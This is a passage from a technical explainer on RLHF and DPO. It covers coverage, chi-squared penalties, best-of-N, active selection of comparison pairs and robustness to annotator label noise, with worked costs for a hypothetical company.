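where C now belongs to the policy that the developer wants to match. Setting β = e/√C makes all three terms equal to e√C. For C = 2 and 40,000 comparisons, that gives a β of 0.025 and a gap of about 0.05. The full bound also contains a factor of about 15 for rewards between 0 and 1, which would multiply the number of comparisons by about 220.

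Zhao and colleagues (2025), who study fixed data, find that coverage does not matter when the gap includes a chi-squared penalty. As long as every answer keeps a positive probability, the regularised gap is Var(Δ)/(2β). The formula is approximately the same under KL, but there the variance is over the optimal policy's answers. With chi-squared it is over the reference policy's answers, and labels on those answers control it. Coverage matters again if the company cares about reward without the penalty, because of the term βC above.

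### Evidence for and against it

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia-1B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
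| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β or too many passes. The results don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO, since the difference in the first row is within the noise. The same β also means a stronger penalty for χPO, which adds the chi-squared term to the KL term.

Other work confirms that DPO is fragile at low β. In *GAW-PO* (2026), DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks peaked near β = 0.02, and DPO lost almost all its performance at the lowest β tested. The paper's own method, which changes how much each token counts in training, kept improving as β fell, so some of DPO's collapse may come from how it updates the model rather than from poor coverage. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence in another way and also reports less over-optimisation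 than DPO on TL;DR with Llama-3-8B.

The best β for χPO depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing C still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats, and checking this requires knowing how uncovered answers would compare with that policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough, however many comparisons the developer collects.

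A more practical objection is that the guarantee requires the compared answers to come from the reference policy. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that UltraFeedback does not meet this requirement, because its answers come from many models, including GPT-4. Their alternative, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It then bases each answer's probability on the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after an adjustment for each prompt.

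On UltraFeedback, PEPO's answers beat the initial model's 76.1% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.7% for χPO. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 87.2% and 82.8%. The theory behind PEPO covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and its sample requirement grows with the square of the number of answers, so its guarantee is of little use for free text. The theory also requires more policies than the experiments used. For one prompt with 1,000 answers and 95% confidence, it requires 59, while the experiments worked best with two or three.

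### Selecting the best of N answers

A company can also leave the reference policy unchanged, draw N answers to each prompt and send the one with the highest learned reward. Best-of-N selection makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so a small N limits the damage from errors in the reward. A refund offer that the reference policy makes once in 1,000 answers appears among 16 draws 1.6% of the time and among 1,000 draws 63% of the time. If the reward model overrates the offer, more customers receive it as N grows.

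Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the plain gap, up to constants, by

C · log(1/e)/N + e√N.

As the number of draws grows, the first term falls because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because they include more overrated answers. With 500,000 comparisons, e is about 0.01. For C = 20, the bound is smallest at about 700 draws, where it is 0.40, and it reaches 1 at 10,000 draws. The best possible guarantee is of order e√C, which is about 0.045 here.

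Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't reach this guarantee in general, whatever N is. With the best N, its gap shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four. Best-of-N does come close to the optimum if the best policy's largest probability ratio is modest, and not only the average.

Their alternative draws answers from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that approximates the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty. The guarantee is of order e√C and doesn't get worse with more draws. At β = 0.1, the method needs on the order of 10 draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while the same procedure with a KL penalty could need about 22,000.

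The measured benefit of the pessimistic method depends on the quality of the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the researchers used the best β for the pessimistic method. They suspect that their tasks favoured best-of-N because each answer was either right or wrong, which made the largest and average ratios equal.

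### Checks before trusting a tuned policy

The company should first find out which model wrote the compared answers. If it was the reference policy, the company can estimate C by sampling answers from the tuned policy and averaging π/π_ref. A few extreme ratios can dominate this average, but C is always at least exp(KL), so the measured KL divergence gives a lower limit. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, C is at least 20. With 20,000 comparisons, e is about 0.05, so the bound e√C on the reward error is at least 0.22. At 6 nats the bound exceeds 1, which is too large to be useful.

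Long answers easily reach such distances, since an average shift of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over 200 tokens. The tuned policy may still be fine, because an unusual answer can consist of familiar features. For a linear reward, the company can check this by computing vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where v is the difference in features between a tuned answer and a reference answer to the same prompt. The average of this quantity over the compared pairs is exactly d_R, or 50. If its average for tuned answers is 800, the typical error in their predicted advantage is about 0.2 instead of 0.05, so a predicted improvement of 0.1 could easily be due to error.

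For a neural reward model, the company can train several copies on separate parts of the data and compare their scores for the tuned policy's answers. Strong disagreement suggests that the scores are unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because all the copies may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A low loss on held-out comparisons does not show that a model will handle answers outside the comparisons well, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data. In experiments by Barla and colleagues, stopping DPO at the lowest held-out loss selected a suboptimal version of the model.

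The most direct check is to have people compare the tuned policy's answers with the reference policy's. For $268, the company gets 400 comparisons, which give the win rate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is just enough to distinguish no improvement from an improvement of 0.2 in reward, at which the tuned policy wins 55% of the time. But a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only a 33% chance of appearing in a random sample of 400. The company should therefore reserve some of the labels for answers with the highest probability ratios or the most disagreement between reward models.

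## Choosing which answers to compare, and when

Pessimism and strong penalties keep a policy away from answers that the comparisons do not cover. A developer can also collect comparisons on those answers by having annotators compare some answers that the policy writes during training. The new labels then cover the kinds of answers the policy is learning to give, and the developer can choose which of its answers to compare.

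### Four ways to collect comparisons

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested four collection procedures against each other at Google DeepMind.

The simplest approach is two-stage RLHF on one fixed batch. The reference policy generates every answer, so early labels don't affect which answers people see later.

Periodic retraining splits the same budget into rounds. After each round, the developer trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the answers for the next round, so the answers improve in a few large steps. In the experiment, a round was 25,600 comparisons, so 200,000 comparisons took about eight rounds. Shorter rounds work better but need more training runs.

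With continuous updating, the developer adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons instead of retraining them, so the answers always come from an almost current policy. The policy generates sixteen answers to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them chosen at random.

Active selection keeps the continuous updates but chooses which pair to label instead of drawing one at random. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair whose label should be most informative.

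### The experiment at Google DeepMind

The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, which Google had fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences. The researchers trained with 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths, and used each prompt once. They kept 1,000 more for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

The researchers simulated human labellers during the experiment with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The reward model scored both answers, and the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability. They used the same simulator to calculate each model's win rate, which was the average probability that the simulator would prefer that model's answer to the untuned model's.

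The algorithm chooses pairs by estimating what the reward model has not yet learned. The researchers attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the main network, and each head gives its own reward. The heads start from different random weights, and each includes a random component that training never changes. Training makes the heads agree on answers like those already compared, but they tend to keep disagreeing on other answers. For each pair, the algorithm computes 100 predictions of the probability that the first answer wins, then selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

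If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, so the algorithm skips pairs that it already believes to be evenly matched. If half the heads predict 30% and half predict 70%, the variance is 0.04. If half predict 90% and half 99%, it is only 0.002. For small disagreements, the variance is about

[p(1 − p)]² · Var(z),

where z is the predicted difference in reward and p the average prediction. A pair scores highly when the heads disagree about the difference and the outcome is still in doubt. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

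With actively chosen pairs, fewer than 20,000 labels were enough to match the win rate that the fixed batch reached with 200,000. At $0.67 per comparison, that is less than $13,400 instead of $134,000. The tenfold gain comes from the whole procedure, including continuous updating, which doesn't require a measure of uncertainty.

### The affirmative nudge

Earlier versions of continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but both reduced the final win rate. The researchers solved the problem with a small constant that they call an affirmative nudge.

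For a pair of answers Y and Y′, the training step changes the log-probability of Y in proportion to

p − 1/2 + nudge,

where p is the reward model's probability that Y beats Y′. The step also treats the pair in reverse order. Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With a nudge of 0.05, they would be +0.25 and −0.15.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain why. A plausible reason is that making one answer less likely makes others more likely, including answers that nobody has compared and that may be nonsense. Without the nudge, the two signals cancel, and half of the training makes answers less likely. The nudge adds a small net push towards answers that the policy already gives.

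### The measured gain and the projected one

The paper also projects that a million labels with active choice would match a billion in a fixed batch, a thousandfold gain. The projection comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each procedure's win rate w after n comparisons. The parameter a sets where the curve leaves 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Equating the two curves shows that the gain is itself a power of n. A gain of 10 at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for active choice as for the fixed batch.

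The projected gain is very sensitive to that ratio. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 230. The projection also assumes that the fixed-batch curve holds for 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment included. Both curves approach a win rate of 100%, but a nine-billion-parameter model may have a lower ceiling, in which case the curves would flatten and comparing them would mean little.

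The tenfold gain was measured under favourable conditions. The simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and come from a single consistent judge, which also does the grading. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, over a narrower range of prompts. A company that pays for human labels should probably plan for a gain of two to five times until its own pilot shows a larger one.

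### How fresh answers improve coverage

Drawing answers from the current policy (on-policy sampling) makes later labels more useful, even without active choice of which answers to compare. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains this for DPO with a log-linear policy. In each round, their version of DPO draws a new batch of pairs from the latest policy and fits the policy to that batch.

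Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and the optimal weights. Two policies at distance r differ in coverage by at most a factor of e^(2r), so a policy closer to the optimal one covers its answers better. The squared error after the next batch is proportional to this coverage factor divided by the batch size. A smaller error then improves the coverage of the following batch.

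The table follows this recursion from a distance of 3, with a batch size that reduces the distance to 1 in the first round.

| Round | Distance before | Worst coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

Drawing all four batches from the initial policy would leave a distance of 0.5. Matching the distance in the last row that way would take about 360 batches. By the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect and only label noise matters, so further improvement needs larger batches.

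The first batch has to be large enough to start this process. With batches a tenth as large, the bound after the first round would be 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner restricted to the initial policy's answers can't escape the coverage factor. To bring the error in the weights below ρ, leaving out constants and the number of parameters, any such method needs at least C/ρ² comparisons on some problems, where C is the coverage factor at the start. On-policy DPO needs about

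the larger of R²/ρ² and C · log(R/ρ),

where R limits the length of the weights. Take C = 1,000, R = 10 and ρ = 0.1, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to a regularised gap of at most 0.001. The fixed source of answers needs 100,000 comparisons ($67,000), and on-policy DPO needs 10,000 ($6,700). The on-policy method pays for poor coverage only in the early rounds, while the other method pays for it in every digit of accuracy.

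Only the theorem's scaling is useful, because with the printed constants, a policy with 500 parameters would need batches of at least 700 million comparisons. The theorem also gives on-policy DPO no advantage if the initial policy already covers the good answers well.

According to the analysis, if coverage worsens quickly with distance, the best schedule has a large first batch, smaller middle batches and a large final batch. The first batch overcomes poor coverage, and the last reduces the noise.

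### When the policy's own randomness is enough

On-policy sampling explores only through the randomness of the policy's answers. If the policy almost never gives the best answer, new rounds of comparisons may never include it. Deliberate exploration makes the policy try answers because their rewards are uncertain.

The theory measures online methods by their regret, the sum of the policy's regularised gaps over all rounds of collection. Regret matters directly if customers receive the answers while the company is still learning. If the gap after t comparisons is about d_R/(βt), regret grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, T. For d_R = 50 and β = 0.1, with each gap capped at 1, regret is about 2,300 after 20,000 comparisons and 3,500 after 200,000. At the slow rate, where each gap is √(d_R/t), the corresponding figures would be about 2,000 and 6,300.

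Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove logarithmic regret without any assumption about coverage. Their optimistic method raises each answer's estimated reward by a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. An overrated answer becomes more likely, so the policy soon tries it and the estimate comes down. The eluder dimension d limits how often this can happen, so reaching a gap of ε takes about d · log N/(βε) samples, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The learner in this theorem observes noisy rewards, but Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for comparisons.

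Greedy sampling leaves out the bonus. In the version for comparisons, one answer comes from the current learned policy and the other from the reference policy. As mentioned earlier, it has the better guarantee only under strong regularisation. For T comparisons, the bounds of Wang and colleagues favour it when

e^(2/β) · log T < d.

For d = 50 and 20,000 comparisons, this requires β above about 1.2, far higher than the company's 0.1. When β is low, the policy can settle on a bad answer early because the penalty is too weak to keep it random enough to try every plausible answer.

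Wang and colleagues tested the crossover in a small simulation, running both methods for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, at values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at high and moderate β, and optimism did better only when β was small. The bonus adds some regret of its own because it leads the policy to try answers that turn out to be bad. Language models have far more than three answers to choose from, so the methods could cross at a quite different value of β.

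### How exploration bonuses fail

A language model has too many possible answers to compute an uncertainty bonus for each one. Several methods instead fit the reward model to the labels while also favouring rewards under which the best regularised policy has a high value. This should make the reward model optimistic about answers that the labels provide little information about.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, the simplest form of this bonus has no effect. Fitting can increase the bonus by adding the same amount to every answer's reward, which changes neither the predicted labels nor the policy. Under other divergences, such as forward KL, the bonus favours answers that the reference policy already gives often. Their alternative bonus uses the reference policy's probabilities so that rare answers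 gain the most, and it generally did better than passive sampling in their experiments. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds a bonus from the comparisons collected so far and proves a regret bound that is smaller on easier problems.

Some methods fix the reward level by measuring rewards relative to a chosen calibration policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that these methods can still compare the wrong pairs. In its example, one answer has reward 1 and two have reward 0, and the calibration policy usually gives the good answer. With probability 4/9, both answers in the first pair are bad. Optimism about the bad answers relative to the good one then makes the method's own policy favour them. The method draws both answers in the next pair from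 that policy, so annotators compare bad answers with each other, which provides no information about the good one.

At β = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, the method has at least a 16% chance of staying in this state for about 11,000 comparisons. Those comparisons would cost $7,400, and the regularised gap would stay at or above 0.5 throughout them.

Always taking one answer from the reference policy avoids this problem, but if that policy's answers are much worse, the new answer wins nearly every time, whether it is the best one or merely decent. Li and Yan therefore compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that both answers improve. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers, they prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1. This bound grows faster than log T but has no factor like e^(1/β).

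### Choosing pairs by optimal design

A company that has to send all its pairs to annotators in one batch can still choose good pairs. Generating answers is cheap, so the company can produce many more than it needs and then choose which pairs to send.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a rule for this. They show that the regularised gap of a DPO policy is, up to constants,

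tr(I · Σ⁻¹) / n.

The matrix Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction in the policy's weights, and the matrix I measures how much an error in each direction changes the policy's answers. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Under their assumptions, no method using the same pairs can do better by more than a constant factor, so the company should choose the pairs that minimize the trace.

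Suppose the policy has two weights, each pair gives information about only one of them, and an error in the first matters nine times as much as an error in the second. If the first weight gets a share s of the labels, the trace is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). An even split gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of the labels on the first weight and gives 16, which saves 20% of the comparisons. Putting nine tenths on the first weight gives 20 again. The saving grows when there are many directions and only a few matter.

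The ideal choice of pairs depends on the optimal policy, which the company doesn't know yet. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead and prove that this is worse by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two policies are. In their simulations, this substitute did almost as well as the ideal design. Drawing pairs according to the reference policy's probabilities did badly, because it kept comparing the same few common answers.

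They also tested the rule on language models. With GPT-2 Large and film reviews, they selected 175 comparisons by choosing either among 1,000 prompts or among eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave higher reward than arbitrary pairs at the same KL divergence. With Pythia-2.8B and the HH-RLHF dataset, they trained on 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs. GPT-4.1 preferred the results of the rule's selection at all three sampling temperatures.

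Kim and colleagues combine a design of this kind with on-policy answers. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that minimises the largest prediction error over all prompts and answers. Two rounds of roughly d_P/(βε) comparisons each are then enough, taking constants as one, and coverage no longer matters. The fixed distribution is hard to compute because the method must solve an optimisation problem over the possible answers for every prompt.

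*PILAF* (2025) changes how the policy generates the two answers. DPO corrects the policy according to the error in the predicted win probability, whereas the training objective depends on errors in reward. For a lopsided pair, a large error in reward barely changes the probability, so DPO corrects it too little. A sampler can compensate by showing each pair more often, in proportion to

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z),

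where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and z is the learned difference in reward. PILAF achieves this by mixing two kinds of pair. In one, both answers come from the current policy. In the other, one answer comes from a version of the policy moved slightly further from the reference, and the other from a version moved slightly back towards it.

The researchers used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. They reported over 40% lower labelling and computing costs in iterative DPO, which collects new pairs after each pass over the data. The correction would matter less for the company because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor varies only from 4 to 5.1, compared with 22 at a reward difference of 3.

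These rules favour different kinds of pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, because their outcomes are the most uncertain, and proves that the number of labels its method needs depends on the difficulty of the problem. PILAF gives extra weight to lopsided pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested several rules with a language model as the judge. One of them, MaxMin, which pairs answers of very different quality, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.111 after DPO, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. But MaxMin beat random pairs only on TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and did worse on the other two. Near-ties may be best for estimating a reward, while pairs with a clear contrast may help DPO by giving the model a better answer to imitate.

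Random selection is also a stronger baseline than it seems. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reached this conclusion by comparing it with active selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels. The active method first chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then filtered the answer pairs by their difference in reward. Answers from a good current policy are already varied and relevant, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve.

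### Delay, engineering and calibration

Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. A simulator can label each batch immediately, but if people needed a working day per batch, collection would take more than a year. Four rounds of about 5,000 would be easier to organise, and the coverage argument suggests they could bring much of the benefit.

Continuous updating also takes more computation per label. Asghari and colleagues generated sixteen answers for each labelled prompt and another sixteen for an unlabelled one, so 20,000 labels involved 640,000 answers. The extra computation is usually worthwhile when annotators are the main expense. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, likewise find that multi-step tasks need labels for only a small fraction of their samples. The engineering cost is harder to estimate, because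 the company must keep two models in training while annotators work and watch for the kind of collapse that led to the affirmative nudge.

Active choice depends on knowing where the reward model is uncertain. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note that early RLHF also chose pairs by disagreement within an ensemble, which made performance worse on some tasks. They use the curvature of the loss in the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters, to estimate the uncertainty of its weights. Li and colleagues regard explicit uncertainty estimates as generally too computationally demanding for large language models, but the 100 heads at Google DeepMind increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

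The heads can also make the same mistake, because they all use the same features from the main network. If those features do not distinguish a correct refund policy from an outdated one, the algorithm has no basis for requesting a comparison between them.

The company can guard against this by choosing perhaps a fifth of its pairs at random. It can then check whether the reward model makes more mistakes where the heads disagree. The random pairs also provide a fair test set, since accuracy on pairs chosen for their difficulty is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

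Whether any of this is worth building depends on the budget. For 20,000 comparisons, a twofold gain saves $6,700 and a fivefold gain saves $10,720, which would pay for very little engineering. At that scale, it makes more sense to select pairs once from a larger pool, or to add one or two rounds with fresh answers. For 500,000 comparisons, a twofold gain saves $167,500, and continuous updating becomes much easier to justify.

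## Allowing for labelling errors and disagreement

The simulated annotators in the Google DeepMind experiment followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real annotators also make mistakes and disagree with one another, and a single batch of labels doesn't show which has happened. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B. The answers may be so close that each person would choose A 60% of the time, a kind of uncertainty the Bradley–Terry model already describes. Or everyone might choose A after a careful reading, but 40 people misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. Or 60 people may consistently prefer A and 40 consistently prefer B.

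Asking the same people again would show whether the split came from lasting preferences. If it did, everyone would repeat their choice, whereas only about 52% would if it came from uncertainty or independent mistakes. To tell uncertainty from mistakes, the company needs pairs in which one answer is clearly better, because people would still make mistakes on those pairs but would not be uncertain.

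### How often annotators agree

Two people who compare the same answers usually agree 60% to 77% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the screened labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate, unscreened group. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four people labelled each of 1,752 pairs, and agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

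An agreement rate of 73% could mean that every pair has a clearly better answer and each annotator errs on about 16% of pairs, or that nobody errs and the two rewards typically differ by about 1.65. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also finds that the accuracy of labels depends jointly on the annotators' ability and on how far apart the answers are. If rewards differed by at most 1, as the company in the running example assumes, agreement could not exceed 61%, so the rewards in real pairs often differ by more than that.

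The researchers in the summarisation project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Much of their disagreement therefore probably came from oversight or unclear criteria, although discussion can also lead people to give in.

### The price of random flips

Suppose mistakes reverse a share f of the labels, whatever the pair. An annotator who guesses on 40% of pairs produces f = 20%, because half the guesses happen to be right. If the better answer would win with probability p, it now wins with probability

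q = f + (1 − 2f) · p.

The Fisher information in one label is the squared slope of q with respect to the reward difference, divided by the variance q(1 − q):

(1 − 2f)² · [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)].

For evenly matched answers, p and q are both 1/2, and the information falls from 1/4 to (1 − 2f)²/4. The company's original 20,000 comparisons then grow as follows:

| Flipped labels | Information left | Comparisons needed | Cost |
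|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20,000 | $13,400 |
| 10% | 64% | 31,250 | $20,900 |
| 20% | 36% | 55,600 | $37,200 |
| 30% | 16% | 125,000 | $83,750 |
| 40% | 4% | 500,000 | $335,000 |

Flipped labels increase the number of labels needed more when one answer is much better than the other. At a reward difference of 3, a 20% flip rate multiplies that number by about 11, compared with 2.8 for evenly matched pairs. The flips raise the worse answer's share of wins from 5% to 23%, which makes it hard to pick out the rare real wins that show how large the difference is.

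Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same factor of 1/(1 − 2f)² for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. Their factor is a ratio of two upper bounds, which alone would not prove that flips reduce statistical efficiency by this much, but the information calculation supports that conclusion for near-even pairs.

### Bias and robust losses

A developer who ignores the flips also learns the wrong reward, however many labels they collect. As *ROPO* (2024) shows for DPO, training fits q instead of p, which pulls every preference probability towards one half. With 20% flips, a true reward difference of 1 is learned as 0.57, a difference of 3 as 1.22, and a difference of 5 as 1.36. The learned difference never exceeds 1.39, so the tuned policy barely distinguishes a bad answer from a much worse one.

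The bias matters less for the company, whose rewards span a range of only 1. All reward differences shrink to between 57% and 60% of their true size, which has about the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.17. Lowering β would undo most of this effect.

Label smoothing, a common remedy, makes this bias worse. It gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − f and the opposite label a weight of f, which pulls the probabilities towards one half a second time. The difference of 1 that looked like 0.57 now looks like 0.34. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead:

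[(1 − f) · loss on the recorded label − f · loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2f).

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. The method was tested on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, using a sentiment model to score the results. It reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83.

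Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) put the correction to a harder test in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, and it was only partly successful. They randomly flipped some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. The table shows each method's percentage win rate against DPO trained without the added flips, as judged by a reward model.

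| Added flips | DPO | Label smoothing | Chowdhury and colleagues | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 55.1 |

The paper's own method, in the last column, gives less weight to labels that the partly trained policy strongly contradicts. It also won 52.8% with no added flips, so not all of its advantage comes from undoing them. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged were flipped.

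One label rarely contains enough information to tell reliably whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ by 1, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one beforehand, then even someone who knows the true rewards will be wrong 27% of the time about whether the label was flipped.

Labelling mistakes may also depend on the pair being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the flip rate vary with features such as the answers' length, since long answers are tiring to compare. Such flips can change which answers look best as well as how large the differences seem. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the angle between DPO's estimated weights and the true ones averaged 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 when flips depended on a feature. Correcting for a single overall flip rate changed neither angle, and the best method reduced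 the angle for feature-dependent flips only to 0.57.

### Three labels on one pair, or one on each of three

Three labels cost the company $2.01 whether they go to one pair or to three different pairs. If the company trains on every label, three labels on one pair carry as much information as one label on each of three similar pairs, but all of that information concerns the same combination of features. It is therefore usually better to label new pairs when producing answers is cheap.

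Companies often reduce repeated labels to a majority vote, which loses information. For evenly matched answers, the majority of three labels is worth 2.25 separate labels. When the better answer wins 95% of the time, the majority is worth only about half of one label for estimating the size of the difference, because nearly all the rare labels favouring the worse answer are outvoted. In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If we treat the researchers' choices as the truth and every disagreement as a flipped label, the majority is worth about 1.5 separate labels. If the labellers had made mistakes independently, agreement would have risen to 81%, so they probably made some of the same mistakes.

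A majority vote can still be the safer choice when the assumed model of labelling is wrong. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse training with m labels per example. If the model is right, the variance in the direction of the estimated weights falls as 1/m when training uses every label, but only as 1/√m with majority votes. If the model is wrong, extra labels per example no longer reduce the variance when training uses every label, but it still falls as 1/√m with majority votes. Majority votes also exaggerate the size of rewards, by about 50% for near-even pairs with three labels, so the company would have to raise β to compensate.

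Repeat labels become more useful as noise rises. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) favours labelling many examples once, as long as annotator quality is above a threshold. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added noise to a set of handwritten digits and found that repeats gained value relative to new examples as the noise increased. In *ActiveLab* (2023), relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. These were classification tasks with one correct class per example, so the 20% threshold may not carry over to preferences. A sensible plan for the company is to spend most of the budget on new pairs and repeat perhaps 5% of them, to estimate the flip rate and find lasting disagreements.

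### Graded answers

Annotation forms often ask how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales, which developers commonly reduce to a binary choice for training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 developers collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

They propose treating each grade as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. Binary labels of 1 and 0 then have a variance of 0.16. Now suppose annotators may also answer "same", scored as 0.5, and do so 40% of the time, choosing the first answer otherwise. The labels still average 0.8, but their variance is 0.06, so each is worth about 2.7 binary labels.

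In their experiment, a reward model simulated the labels. Using labels with five levels instead of two raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% on an unfamiliar benchmark, but only from 93.3% to 93.7% on familiar data.

Human grades probably carry less information than simulated ones, because "slightly better" describes one person's impression rather than a share of the population. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset with several annotators per pair. When all the other annotators favoured the same answer, the remaining annotator was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree if the others had stated strong preferences. The company can keep grades that annotators have already given at no extra cost, but they may not reduce the number of comparisons it needs.

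### Checks, pay and training

Reviewing the labels can make them more consistent. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reached 0.890. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these figures are not comparable with the percentages above.

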